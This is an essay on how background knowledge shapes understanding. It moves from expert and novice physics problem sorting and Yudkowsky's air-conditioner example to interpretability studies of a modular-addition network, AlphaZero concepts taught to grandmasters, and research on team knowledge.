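Someone can have a concept and still not see where it applies. For example, a physics problem about a block sliding down a ramp looks different from one about a ball swinging on a string, but if both ask for the speed at the lowest point, the same law, conservation of energy, solves them. Two other problems might both involve ramps but need different laws.

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving any. The PhD students made an average of 8.4 groups and the undergraduates 8.6. The undergraduates sorted the problems by the objects in them, giving reasons such as "blocks on inclined planes", while the PhD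 students sorted them by physical law, such as the conservation of energy or Newton's second law. The PhD students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately, including two that were identical except for the question at the end. A student with one course in mechanics again grouped the problems by their objects, while a professor's groups matched the intended laws in all but one case. A fourth-year physics student fell in between, splitting problems that needed the same law into separate groups according to their objects.

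The undergraduates had just spent a semester on these laws and could presumably have stated them. They had not learned to recognise which law applies to a problem, and that skill is also part of background. A researcher who examines an unfamiliar machine can make the same kind of mistake. Sorting the 6502's transistors by the video game they affect is like sorting physics problems by whether they contain a ramp. An engineer would sort the transistors by their function in the processor.

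This experiment needs more caveats than the chess experiment. Its sample was tiny, and *Interpreting Card-sorting data with categorization graphs* (2011) describes its design and analysis as unclear, although scholars had by then cited the original paper more than 3,000 times. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, ran a similar test on 403 students in three introductory classes, 21 graduate students and seven professors. In one of the large classes, 42 per cent of students made a group for energy and 22 per cent made one for Newton's second law, whereas none of the eight undergraduates in the original experiment had made either. At most about a quarter made a group for ramps, compared with half of the original undergraduates.

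The comparison isn't exact, because only seven of the original problems survive, but Mason and Singh found a similar mixture within their own study. Students in the class that used calculus grouped about 34 per cent of the problems by the right principle, compared with 19 per cent for those in a less mathematical class. The graduate students did better on average, though many scored no higher than the better beginners, and the professors did much better than both groups. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that misleading surface similarities hurt experts' judgements too, and that novices could sometimes use principles. So people move gradually from objects towards principles as they learn, with no sharp line between novices and experts.

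### The air conditioner in the tenth century

In an example Eliezer Yudkowsky gives on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, someone in the tenth century wants to know how people a thousand years later will cool their houses. This person lacks far more background than a title or a semester of physics could supply.

1. The tenth-century person understands the problem and can suggest solutions. They might propose building the house somewhere cooler, or diverting a stream through the living room.
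2. An air conditioner works by means of physical laws that this person doesn't know.
3. Someone who doesn't know these laws can't see from a design that it will cool anything.
4. So even if the person somehow came up with the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they wouldn't expect it to work until someone told them the missing facts.

Yudkowsky stresses that the difficulty isn't a lack of speed or cleverness. He mentions the relation between pressure and temperature, and the way electricity can power a compressor motor, and leaves the rest of the missing facts to the reader. A fuller list, in the order a person would have to learn them, might look like this:

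1. To cool a room, you have to move heat out of it. Left to itself, heat flows only from warmer things to cooler ones, so on a hot day it flows in.
2. Gases are substances that push on whatever contains them. This push is called pressure, and a pump can raise it by squeezing the gas into a smaller space.
3. Squeezing a gas makes it hotter.
4. A liquid takes in heat when it evaporates, and the vapour gives that heat back when it becomes liquid again. At lower pressure, a liquid boils at a lower temperature.
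5. A fluid sealed in a loop of pipe can therefore carry heat out of a house. It boils at low pressure indoors and takes heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outside, where it gives up its heat and becomes liquid. A narrow valve lowers the pressure again, and the fluid returns indoors.
6. An electric current can turn a motor, which can drive the compressor.

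The tenth-century reader already knows some of this. People had long known that wet skin feels cold in the wind, and had kept water cool in porous jars, but they had no reason to connect these things with a pump. The sealed loop makes sense only to someone who has learned the earlier facts about heat, pressure and evaporation. Electricity is a separate topic that the reader could learn first, last or not at all, since a waterwheel could also turn the compressor, and those were common in the tenth century. A reader who understood the loop would see why the machine cools, and would only need the wire explained.

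Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses the example to define strong cognitive uncontainability, which builds on a weaker property. An agent, meaning a person or system that pursues goals, is cognitively uncontainable for us if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable in this sense for a beginner, who can't imagine everything it might do but still knows the rules and can recognise checkmate. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that we don't and can use them to form plans that we wouldn't recognise in advance as likely to succeed. The twentieth century is strongly uncontainable for the tenth on the problem of cooling a house.

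The property depends on the subject as well as on the agent. No noughts and crosses player, however intelligent, can surprise someone who has mastered the game unless it can act outside the game. Yudkowsky calls it arguable that most real-world problems are more like cooling a house, and that no one in the tenth century could have verified their best modern solutions. There are surely many exceptions. For example, a tenth-century reader who knew about ink, seals and wine presses could probably see from a drawing how a printing press works.

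### Inferential distance

A tenth-century reader is much further from understanding an air conditioner than a printing press. LessWrong's *inferential distance* measures this gap as the number of steps or concepts that one person must share with another before the other can follow the point. The distance depends on the listener. Explaining the air conditioner might take six steps for the tenth-century reader but only one, about the motor, for an engineer of 1850 who already knew about steam and refrigeration.

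The number of steps is only a rough guide, because nobody can say exactly where one step ends and another begins. "Gases have pressure" is one step in the list above, but a teacher might need a week and several demonstrations to teach it.

The background a listener lacks can also be a standard for judging evidence. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky imagines a biologist defending the theory of evolution to a physicist by saying that it is the simplest explanation. The physicist will take this seriously because physicists learn how well simple theories have done in the history of science. To someone without that training, it may sound like a mildly interesting remark. If the biologist doesn't notice that the listener lacks this training, each is likely to think the other is being foolish. Yudkowsky advises starting from what the audience already accepts and laying out every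 step from there.

He thinks people generally underestimate these distances, and offers an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everyone had nearly the same background. Someone who discovered an oasis had to say where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis is. People therefore expect others to be only one step away. This is plausible, but he gives no direct evidence for it.

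The work on chess suggests a simpler explanation. Chase and Simon say that experts come to see at once, without conscious thought, what they used to work out slowly. A refrigeration engineer sees the whole loop of pipe as one chunk and has forgotten that it was ever several steps, so an explanation that mentions only the loop seems complete to the engineer.

Chunking also explains why stating all the steps may not be enough. Someone who hears six new ideas in two minutes has to keep the earlier ones in working memory while following the later ones, and soon runs out of room. They need time and practice with each idea until it takes up only one place there.

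### Can the tenth-century reader catch up?

In the 2015 version of his example, Yudkowsky specifies that we show people the sketch "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". With that condition, the conclusion is hard to dispute, because it is close to saying that people who lack the background, and have no way of getting it, will go on lacking it. But like the chip experiment, the example shows that a person may learn nothing about what a machine is for from a complete and accurate description of it.

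If we drop the condition, one option is for the reader to build the machine. A tenth-century workshop couldn't make the sealed pipes, the fluid or the motor, but suppose a visitor from the future brought the parts. The reader would assemble them, switch on the machine and feel cold air. They would then have excellent reason to expect a second machine built from the same blueprint to cool a room, but they still wouldn't understand why.

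They could also investigate. They would notice that one section of pipe is hot and another is cold, that the difference disappears when the compressor stops, and that adjusting the valve changes the pipes' temperature. From this, a patient reader might discover that squeezing a vapour heats it. The blueprint would then become useful, because it shows which part to try next.

People can safely try out an air conditioner to see what it does, but trying out a plan may not be safe if nobody can undo the results. In that case it matters that people can't recognise in advance what the plan will do, because someone who has to approve it before anyone carries it out can't rely on watching it work.

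The reader could also get help from a teacher. The six steps above involve school physics and a little engineering, and many ordinary students learn them. There is no reason to think that people in the tenth century had less capable brains than people today. A child born then and brought up today would learn about compressors along with everyone else. An adult might find it harder because they would have more old ideas to give up, but the physics experiments suggest that adults also learn to see principles they used to miss. *Using Categorization of Problems as an Instructional Tool to Help Introductory Students Learn Physics* (2016) proposes turning the sorting test into a lesson, in which students sort problems in small groups and discuss which ones share a principle.

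The air conditioner example shows that understanding depends on background, and that a person can lack so much of it that even a perfect blueprint is useless to them. It doesn't show that some things are permanently beyond human understanding. Showing that would require a case where someone learned all the prerequisites and still failed, and people who learn the prerequisites for air conditioners routinely come to understand them. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't claim a permanent limit either, since it refers to areas of cause and effect that a person can't "currently" model, and to solutions they wouldn't expect to work without further background facts.

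The air conditioning example also doesn't show that people can learn everything. Air conditioning once baffled everyone and no longer does, but a list of such things can include only obstacles people have overcome. Any ideas that no human mind can grasp would be missing from it, so deciding whether such ideas exist will take a different kind of evidence.

The tenth-century reader also has an advantage over someone trying to understand a neural network today, because other people already know the facts the reader is missing and a teacher can explain them in the right order. Interpretability researchers still have to discover which facts they are missing.

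## The concepts a person needs to read a network

In one well-known case, the researchers already had the background they needed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network did a simple kind of arithmetic it had learned. Nobody had programmed the method into the network, but anyone who remembers some school trigonometry can follow it.

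### Adding on a clock

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the numbers on a clock start again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition and write it as 9 + 5 = 2 (mod 12). The network did the same kind of sum on an imaginary clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which equals 13 on this clock because 126 is 13 more than 113.

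Nanda and colleagues used a small version of the networks behind language models, with one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. It received two numbers and an equals sign, and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The numbers started as 113 unrelated symbols, with nothing in the input to indicate that 56 comes after 55 or that 0 follows 112.

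The network quickly memorised all the training pairs but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The network had clearly found a general method, but its answers didn't show what the method was.

### The network's method

The method turns numbers into angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Sums past 12 need no extra step, because a full turn ends where it began.

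The network stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, which together fix a point on a circle. It can then find the cosine and sine of the combined angle without ever handling the angles themselves, using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 270 and 150 degrees, the first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees.

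Finally, the network chooses an answer by scoring each candidate c with the formula cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where a and b are the numbers to add, p is the number of hours on the clock, and 2π is a full turn. The whole number k is called the frequency. Suppose k is 1 and the sum is 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock. For c = 2, a + b − c is 12, a full turn, and the score is 1, the highest possible. For c = 3, a + b − c is 11, eleven twelfths of a turn, and the score is about 0.87. For c = 8, opposite 2 on the clock, the score is −1.

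So 2 scores highest, but 3 comes close. On a clock with 113 hours the scores are even closer, and an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998. The network solves this by using several frequencies and adding up the scores. The frequency is the number of times you go round the circle in counting through all 113 numbers. At a frequency of 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a turn, so neighbouring numbers are well apart. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5, because it scores 1 at every frequency, while an answer that is wrong by one gets about −2.

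### How the researchers found and tested it

The first clue was that the values inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. The Fourier transform, a standard mathematical tool, finds the separate waves that add up to such a pattern. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the table of numbers in which the network stores its 113 symbols. All but six frequencies were negligible, and the later parts of the network used five of those six.

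*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) argues that people could decode this network only because they could recognise Fourier structure. The essay argues for funding American mathematics, but it seems right on this point. A researcher who had never heard of Fourier analysis could have made the same recordings, but would have seen the activations of 512 neurons rise and fall for no obvious reason.

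But a pattern can be a by-product, as the rhythms in the MOS 6502 chip turned out to be. Nanda and colleagues therefore had to show that their network used the waves to compute its answers. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activity. When they replaced the output of all 433 neurons with the values from these formulas, the network's error rose by only 3 per cent and it got just as many answers right. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the error much larger, while removing everything except those five cut the original error by 70 per cent.

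These results are strong evidence because the researchers changed the network instead of only observing it. The results also let them explain why the network succeeded so late. They measured how much it relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training, and found that the general method began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data and was in place by about 9,400. Performance on unseen pairs rose sharply only after that, while training was removing the memorised answers. Training removed them because it penalised large weights, and memorising needs larger weights than the general method. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, Varma and colleagues later described grokking as a competition between the two methods. Their account predicted effects that experiments then confirmed, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses a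 general method it had learned.

The explanation doesn't fully match what the network does. The five frequencies account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and 79 neurons fit the simple formula less well. Nanda and colleagues also say that the analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network is tiny and does only one thing.

### Similar networks with other methods

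A network that does modular addition may not use this method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found two methods in such networks, which they called the Clock, because it resembles the way people read a clock, and the Pizza. The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it works with the average of the two points instead of adding their angles. *Clustering and Alignment* calls it "unfamiliar, but interpretable".

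A reader who knew only the Clock could see the circle and wrongly conclude that the network was using the Clock. Background knowledge helps people know what to look for, but they still need experiments to find out whether it is there. The Pizza is also encouraging, because people could work it out using geometry they already knew, even though nobody had a name for the method beforehand.

Other tasks require different background knowledge. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studied how networks learn a wider family of mathematical operations, points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. *Clustering and Alignment* describes work by Quirke and Barez on networks that do ordinary addition with multi-digit numbers. These networks handle the digits in parallel and use different methods for different positions. A person who could read the network that adds on a 113-hour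 clock would therefore have to learn something new to read one that adds 36 and 59.

### Looking for chess concepts that people lack

Fourier's mathematics was about two centuries old when researchers found it in a network, but a network could also rely on an idea that no person has had. The best place to look for such ideas is a task that networks do better than people, such as chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

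They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that a person or program can learn and then use to solve a problem. They represent a concept inside AlphaZero as a list of numbers, one for each neuron in a layer. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a position, they multiply each neuron's activity by the corresponding number and add up the results.

AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a network with a search through possible continuations, so in any position it prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference. To find it, they looked for the simplest list, the one with the most zeros, that gave a higher total at every step of the preferred line than in the rejected ones. If the point of a plan was to prevent something, they looked for a lower total. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero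 disagreed about the best move, to find concepts it had learned late in training.

This produced many candidates. Some were already familiar to people and others applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways.

1. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
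2. They tested whether the concept was new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

Fewer than two in every hundred candidates survived both stages.

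### What four grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study. All four held or had held a world championship title. The researchers wanted players like these because people most easily learn ideas that lie just beyond what they already know, and only the best players are that close to an idea that is new to chess.

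Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in 12 to 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play. Finally, they tried a new set of puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them, or said which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
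|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

One puzzle shows what a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn has moved forward and left the king weaker. Several moves later, this weakness allows White to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained what it provoked. This player solved none of the four puzzles for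 that concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

Teaching didn't always work. The 2023 version describes a concept that involves giving up a pawn to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught it but missed the move in another puzzle afterwards. The grandmaster had considered the right move but rejected it because of a reply by Black that AlphaZero rates as poor. Schut and colleagues think this concept may need more examples.

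Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and went down for two. The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern and average can't have a standard error much below 0.3. The improvement would probably still be more than luck, but it is much less certain than the reported error implies.

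The grandmaster study also had no comparison group. When Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to a network, they checked that the concept's own examples helped more than random ones. They didn't do this with the grandmasters, who may have improved because they got used to AlphaZero's style or expected surprising moves the second time. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level always look for surprising moves. That may be true, but a second group who studied random AlphaZero positions would have shown whether the concepts themselves helped. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say it needs repeating on a larger scale.

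Although the study is small, it makes it likely that people can learn some of a machine's new concepts, because a few people learning a few of them would be enough to show this. It can't show that people could learn most of them, because the researchers tested only concepts that another network had already learned.

The grandmasters also learned something about chess, but not how AlphaZero's weights produce its moves. Someone explaining the weights would need to know the concept, as Nanda and colleagues needed to know about Fourier transforms, but would still have most of the work to do.

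### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, but the concepts still have no names, which makes them hard to discuss. Chess players can discuss games quickly because they share words such as "fork" and "pin". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts too.

Hewitt and colleagues favor new words partly because familiar ones can mislead. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron in a language model whose activity followed the mood of a text, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would have reminded everyone that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A good word is also neither too specific nor too vague. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely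 be useful, and "thing" conveys almost no information.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even though longer descriptions in existing words may always be able to replace them. Without the word "house", for example, we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat". Such a word labels a chunk, so it helps only people who already have the knowledge behind it. Hewitt and colleagues also say that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

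They also tested the idea. For each new word, they trained only the list of numbers the model looks up for it and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training data paired prompts containing the word with examples of the answers it should produce. One word was meant to make answers more varied. When they asked Gemma, a small Google model, to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20 per cent chance of having hit a number chosen at random. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses became much more varied.

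That experiment taught the model a human concept. Only one of their experiments started from a concept of the model's own. They trained a word on the answers that Gemma rated highest, then asked for answers that were "extremely" or "extremely not" good in this sense. The first kind were effusive, and the second included refusals to answer. But Gemma's ratings of them differed just slightly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word only loosely captured what Gemma rates highly.

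In a second paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked the model to explain its new words. They trained seven words, for behaviours such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence replies. To check an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the effect was the same. On average, the words moved Gemma's behaviour 92 per cent of the way from its usual level to the level in the training examples, and the explanations moved it 83 per cent of the way. But the explanation of a word that made Gemma use "like" all the time moved it only 32 per cent of the way.

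Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence replies, and it offered "lack". No English speaker would take "give me a lack answer" to mean "be brief", but when the researchers tried it, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16. It also worked on a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose typical answer went from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

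The word "lack" surprised people, but it stood for an ordinary concept, a short answer, which they had no trouble understanding. The researchers had picked the concepts behind all seven words, so the experiments don't show that a new word could bring out a concept no human has. They do suggest that a person who finds something strange in a model should first check whether it is a familiar idea under an unfamiliar label.

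### Concepts with no human counterpart

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider the more extreme possibility that a language model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign", and propose a field to study them.

Pierucci and colleagues' main idea is that researchers could find a recurring pattern of activity, measure it, switch it on and off, and record the effects without knowing what it means. They imagine a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call this "broken expectations", but the pattern could represent something more precise that the phrase only roughly describes.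 This example, like all the others in the paper, is invented.

They use an argument from set theory to show that such things could exist. Any way of dividing a network's possible internal states into two groups is a distinction the network could in principle make. Three states allow eight such groupings, and N states allow 2^N. If we treat the activity of neurons as varying continuously, there are infinitely many states, and Cantor's theorem implies that there are more groupings than finite descriptions, so some distinctions can't be described in any language.

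The mathematics is correct but has little bearing on real models. The same argument applies to the air in a room, and nobody concludes that air contains alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that nearly all of these groupings are arbitrary and that a model doesn't use them. They also point out that a real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so every distinction has a finite description, though it may be far too long to be useful. If a network actually computes a distinction, that distinction has a description no longer than the code and weights that compute it.

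Pierucci and colleagues' other argument is better. They ask why interpretability researchers, who look inside huge networks, keep finding concepts they already know, and they answer that most methods can't find anything else. A researcher typically picks a concept such as truthfulness or refusal, collects labelled examples and looks for activity that matches the labels. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers tend to judge it by whether people can name what it finds. This is a good reason not to treat a long list of familiar findings as a fair sample of what networks contain, but it isn't evidence that they contain anything unfamiliar.

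Pierucci and colleagues suggest three signs of a xeno-representation: researchers can find it reliably, changing it has consistent effects, and attempts to describe it give weak or unstable results. Whether a pattern shows all three depends on the observer's background. The five frequencies in Nanda's network would have shown all three to someone who had never learned about sine waves, but not after that person had studied trigonometry for a few weeks. So a pattern that passes the test may be beyond human concepts, or it may only require a background that the observer lacks. Pierucci and colleagues allow for this second possibility, since they hope that researchers will eventually be able to explain some of what they find.

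Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, has a similar worry that AI systems may produce scientific results in concepts that don't map onto ours. He compares this to the arrival of germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics. The comparison is partly reassuring, because each of those theories required people to think in new terms and each is now in textbooks. But Carter points out that such changes used to take generations, and that AI could require them within months.

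### Whether networks and people arrive at the same concepts

Most machine concepts may be familiar to people. Networks and people deal with the same world, and if some ways of dividing it up are better than others, both may discover them. Language models may also share our concepts because they learn from text that people wrote.

AlphaZero is a better test because it never saw how people play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from its trained network. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary of this work, AlphaZero learned many of these concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 steps into training, and rediscovered much of what people know about openings between 25,000 and 60,000. The modular addition network also discovered on its own mathematics that people already knew.

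This is good evidence that the overlap is large, but the chess study has the weakness that Pierucci and colleagues describe. It mostly tested for human concepts, so it couldn't have found many others. However, a method in the study that needs no labels also found several patterns that people could interpret. A researcher may also be able to detect a concept in a network's activity even though the network doesn't use it.

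Other researchers have compared networks with each other. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable they move towards one shared picture of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić then corrected the measurements for the size of the models, and most of the evidence for a single overall picture disappeared. The models still agreed about which things are close neighbours. Two models might both put cats near dogs and violins near cellos, but disagree about how far the animals are from the instruments. Agreement between networks also doesn't show agreement with people, since two networks could share a concept that no person has.

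Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the gap will close. They accept that the overlap grew as models caught up with human abilities, but expect it to shrink again as models overtake us, because we can't already have the concepts behind skills we lack. They also mention that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's answer, for reasons nobody can explain. This second point is weaker, because such behaviour may come from a flaw in the mechanism rather than a concept.

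In chess, where AlphaZero overtook people long ago, the gap looks real but fairly narrow. Schut and colleagues measured the variety of activity that AlphaZero's games and human games produced in one of the network's late layers. Describing the activity took 8,269 independent dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since it doesn't measure how much the two sets have in common. The new concepts were also related to old ones. The one behind the bishop move was linked to known ideas about gaining space and recapturing pieces, and Schut and colleagues say the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play.

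A grandmaster already knows the parts of such a concept and only has to learn how they fit together, which may be why a few examples were enough. We would learn more about the size of the gap from the candidate concepts that the second network failed to learn. Many are probably useless, but some may be sound ideas with parts that no player knows yet. Schut and colleagues didn't show the grandmasters any of these candidates.

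## Whether the background fits into a career or a team

Learning to interpret a large language model might take far longer than learning a new chess idea, perhaps longer than a working life. Older fields have faced this problem for centuries. Economists have measured how researchers cope as knowledge accumulates, and in 2026 mathematicians had to decide what to do with important proofs that no person had written.

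### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* (Jones, 2008) argues that newcomers must first learn what is already known, and that this takes longer as knowledge grows. They can study for longer, which leaves less of their lives for research, or they can learn a narrower field, but then they need colleagues who know the rest.

Jones looked for these effects in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, or 35 per cent. To measure training, he found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors and calculated their age at first patent, which rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he counted how often people who invented alone switched technical fields between patents. They switched less often over time, which he interprets as a 6 per cent increase in specialisation per decade.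 In an earlier paper, *Age and Great Invention* (2005), he found that innovators at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas eight years later in life than those at its start.

He also compared fields. He estimated how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where this number was larger, inventors worked in larger teams and changed fields less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, for example, and patents for amusement devices had 1.41. But inventors were about 29 at their first patent in nearly every field, however much knowledge lay behind the field's patents.

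Inventors study for about as long in deep fields as in others, although one would expect deep fields to require more learning. Jones's explanation is that people choose their fields, and few would accept extra years of study for the same income, so inventors in deeper fields learn a smaller part of them instead. This is plausible, but he built his model to fit the finding, so the finding isn't independent support for the model.

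The age at first patent is rising slowly. At 0.66 years per decade, a three-year delay would take 45 years. The true rate may be higher, because Jones counted only people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, which excluded anyone who trained for longer. Still, these figures don't suggest that inventors are close to running out of time to train. They have coped mostly by learning a smaller share of what there is to know.

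### Later evidence, and how theories shorten the climb

Teams have continued to grow. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, studied about 48,000 articles from six fields and estimated that the number of authors per article rose by 37 per cent between 2010 and 2022. Articles also became slightly narrower in topic, but established authors had worked on about as wide a range of topics in the years before 2019–2022 as in the years before 2010–2014.

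This is only weak evidence against Jones's prediction that individuals specialise more, because a statistician who works with biologists one year and economists the next will have a broad list of publications without learning much of either subject. Jones avoided this problem by looking only at people who invented alone.

*Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015) estimates how much of a field's intellectual territory a set of papers covers. In physics and astronomy, papers by single authors and small teams cover as much as the whole field does, while papers by physics teams of more than 100 people cover only 35 per cent. So the growth of knowledge hasn't closed off large areas of physics to people working alone. But this result describes all their papers taken together, and each author may know only one corner of the field. Teams can also grow for reasons unrelated to training,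 such as cheap communication and expensive equipment.

A more basic objection is that people keep finding ways to reduce how much a newcomer has to learn. A student today can learn Newton's law of gravity in a few lessons and skip the elaborate systems of circles that astronomers once used to predict the positions of the planets. In Jones's model, the amount an inventor has to learn is the breadth of the chosen field multiplied by its depth. He assumes that depth increases as technology advances, but a theory that replaces many separate facts would reduce it.

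The patent data suggest that, at least in technology, new knowledge has outpaced this kind of simplification. Interpretability may be different because it is so young. For example, recognising the waves in the modular addition network replaced a description of 512 separate neurons with one based mostly on five frequencies. Nobody has written a course on reading language models, so any estimate of how long it would take to learn is a guess, and the right theory could make that time much shorter.

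### What a team can understand

If the background doesn't fit into one career, several people can divide it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues that much of science already works this way. His main example is an experiment on the lifetimes of subatomic particles, reported in a paper with 99 authors. No author had the time or the skills to gather all the evidence, so each had to trust the others for most of it. Hardwig thinks this is rational, because someone who insisted on checking everything personally would often do it badly. He suggests that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

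But people can believe the physicists without understanding why the particles last as long as they do. Shevchenko (2024) warns in *On epistemic dependence* that accepting such dependence uncritically can open a gap between knowledge and understanding. So it isn't obvious that a group can understand something when no member does.

The philosopher Kenneth Boyd distinguishes two views of group understanding. On the deflationary view, a group understands something only if most or all of its members do. On the inflationary view, the group's understanding doesn't depend only on whether its members understand.

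The invention of the microprocessor is a good test of both views. Jones takes the story from the writer Michael Malone. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their plan into a working chip. Malone thinks Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Suppose someone had asked these three whether the chip would still work if its clock ran twice as fast. Hoff and Mazor might have known which operations had to finish within one tick, and Faggin might have known how long the circuits would take to do them. Together they could have worked out the answer and explained it, so the team would have passed the practical test of understanding even though no one member had the whole answer.

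The deflationary view seems too strict. It implies that Hoff, Mazor and Faggin still don't understand the chip, and that nobody understands a modern processor or an airliner either. Yet the people who build airliners can say what would happen if an engine failed or a wing were longer, and why. The inflationary view fits these cases better, but only if it requires the members of a team to communicate. If the three had never spoken to each other, they would have had the same knowledge between them but no way to answer the question.

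Team members still depend on each other in the way Hardwig describes. Hoff would have had to take Faggin's timings on trust, although he could still have seen how they affected the answer. Each member therefore needs to know one field in depth and enough about the neighbouring fields to ask useful questions and recognise useful replies.

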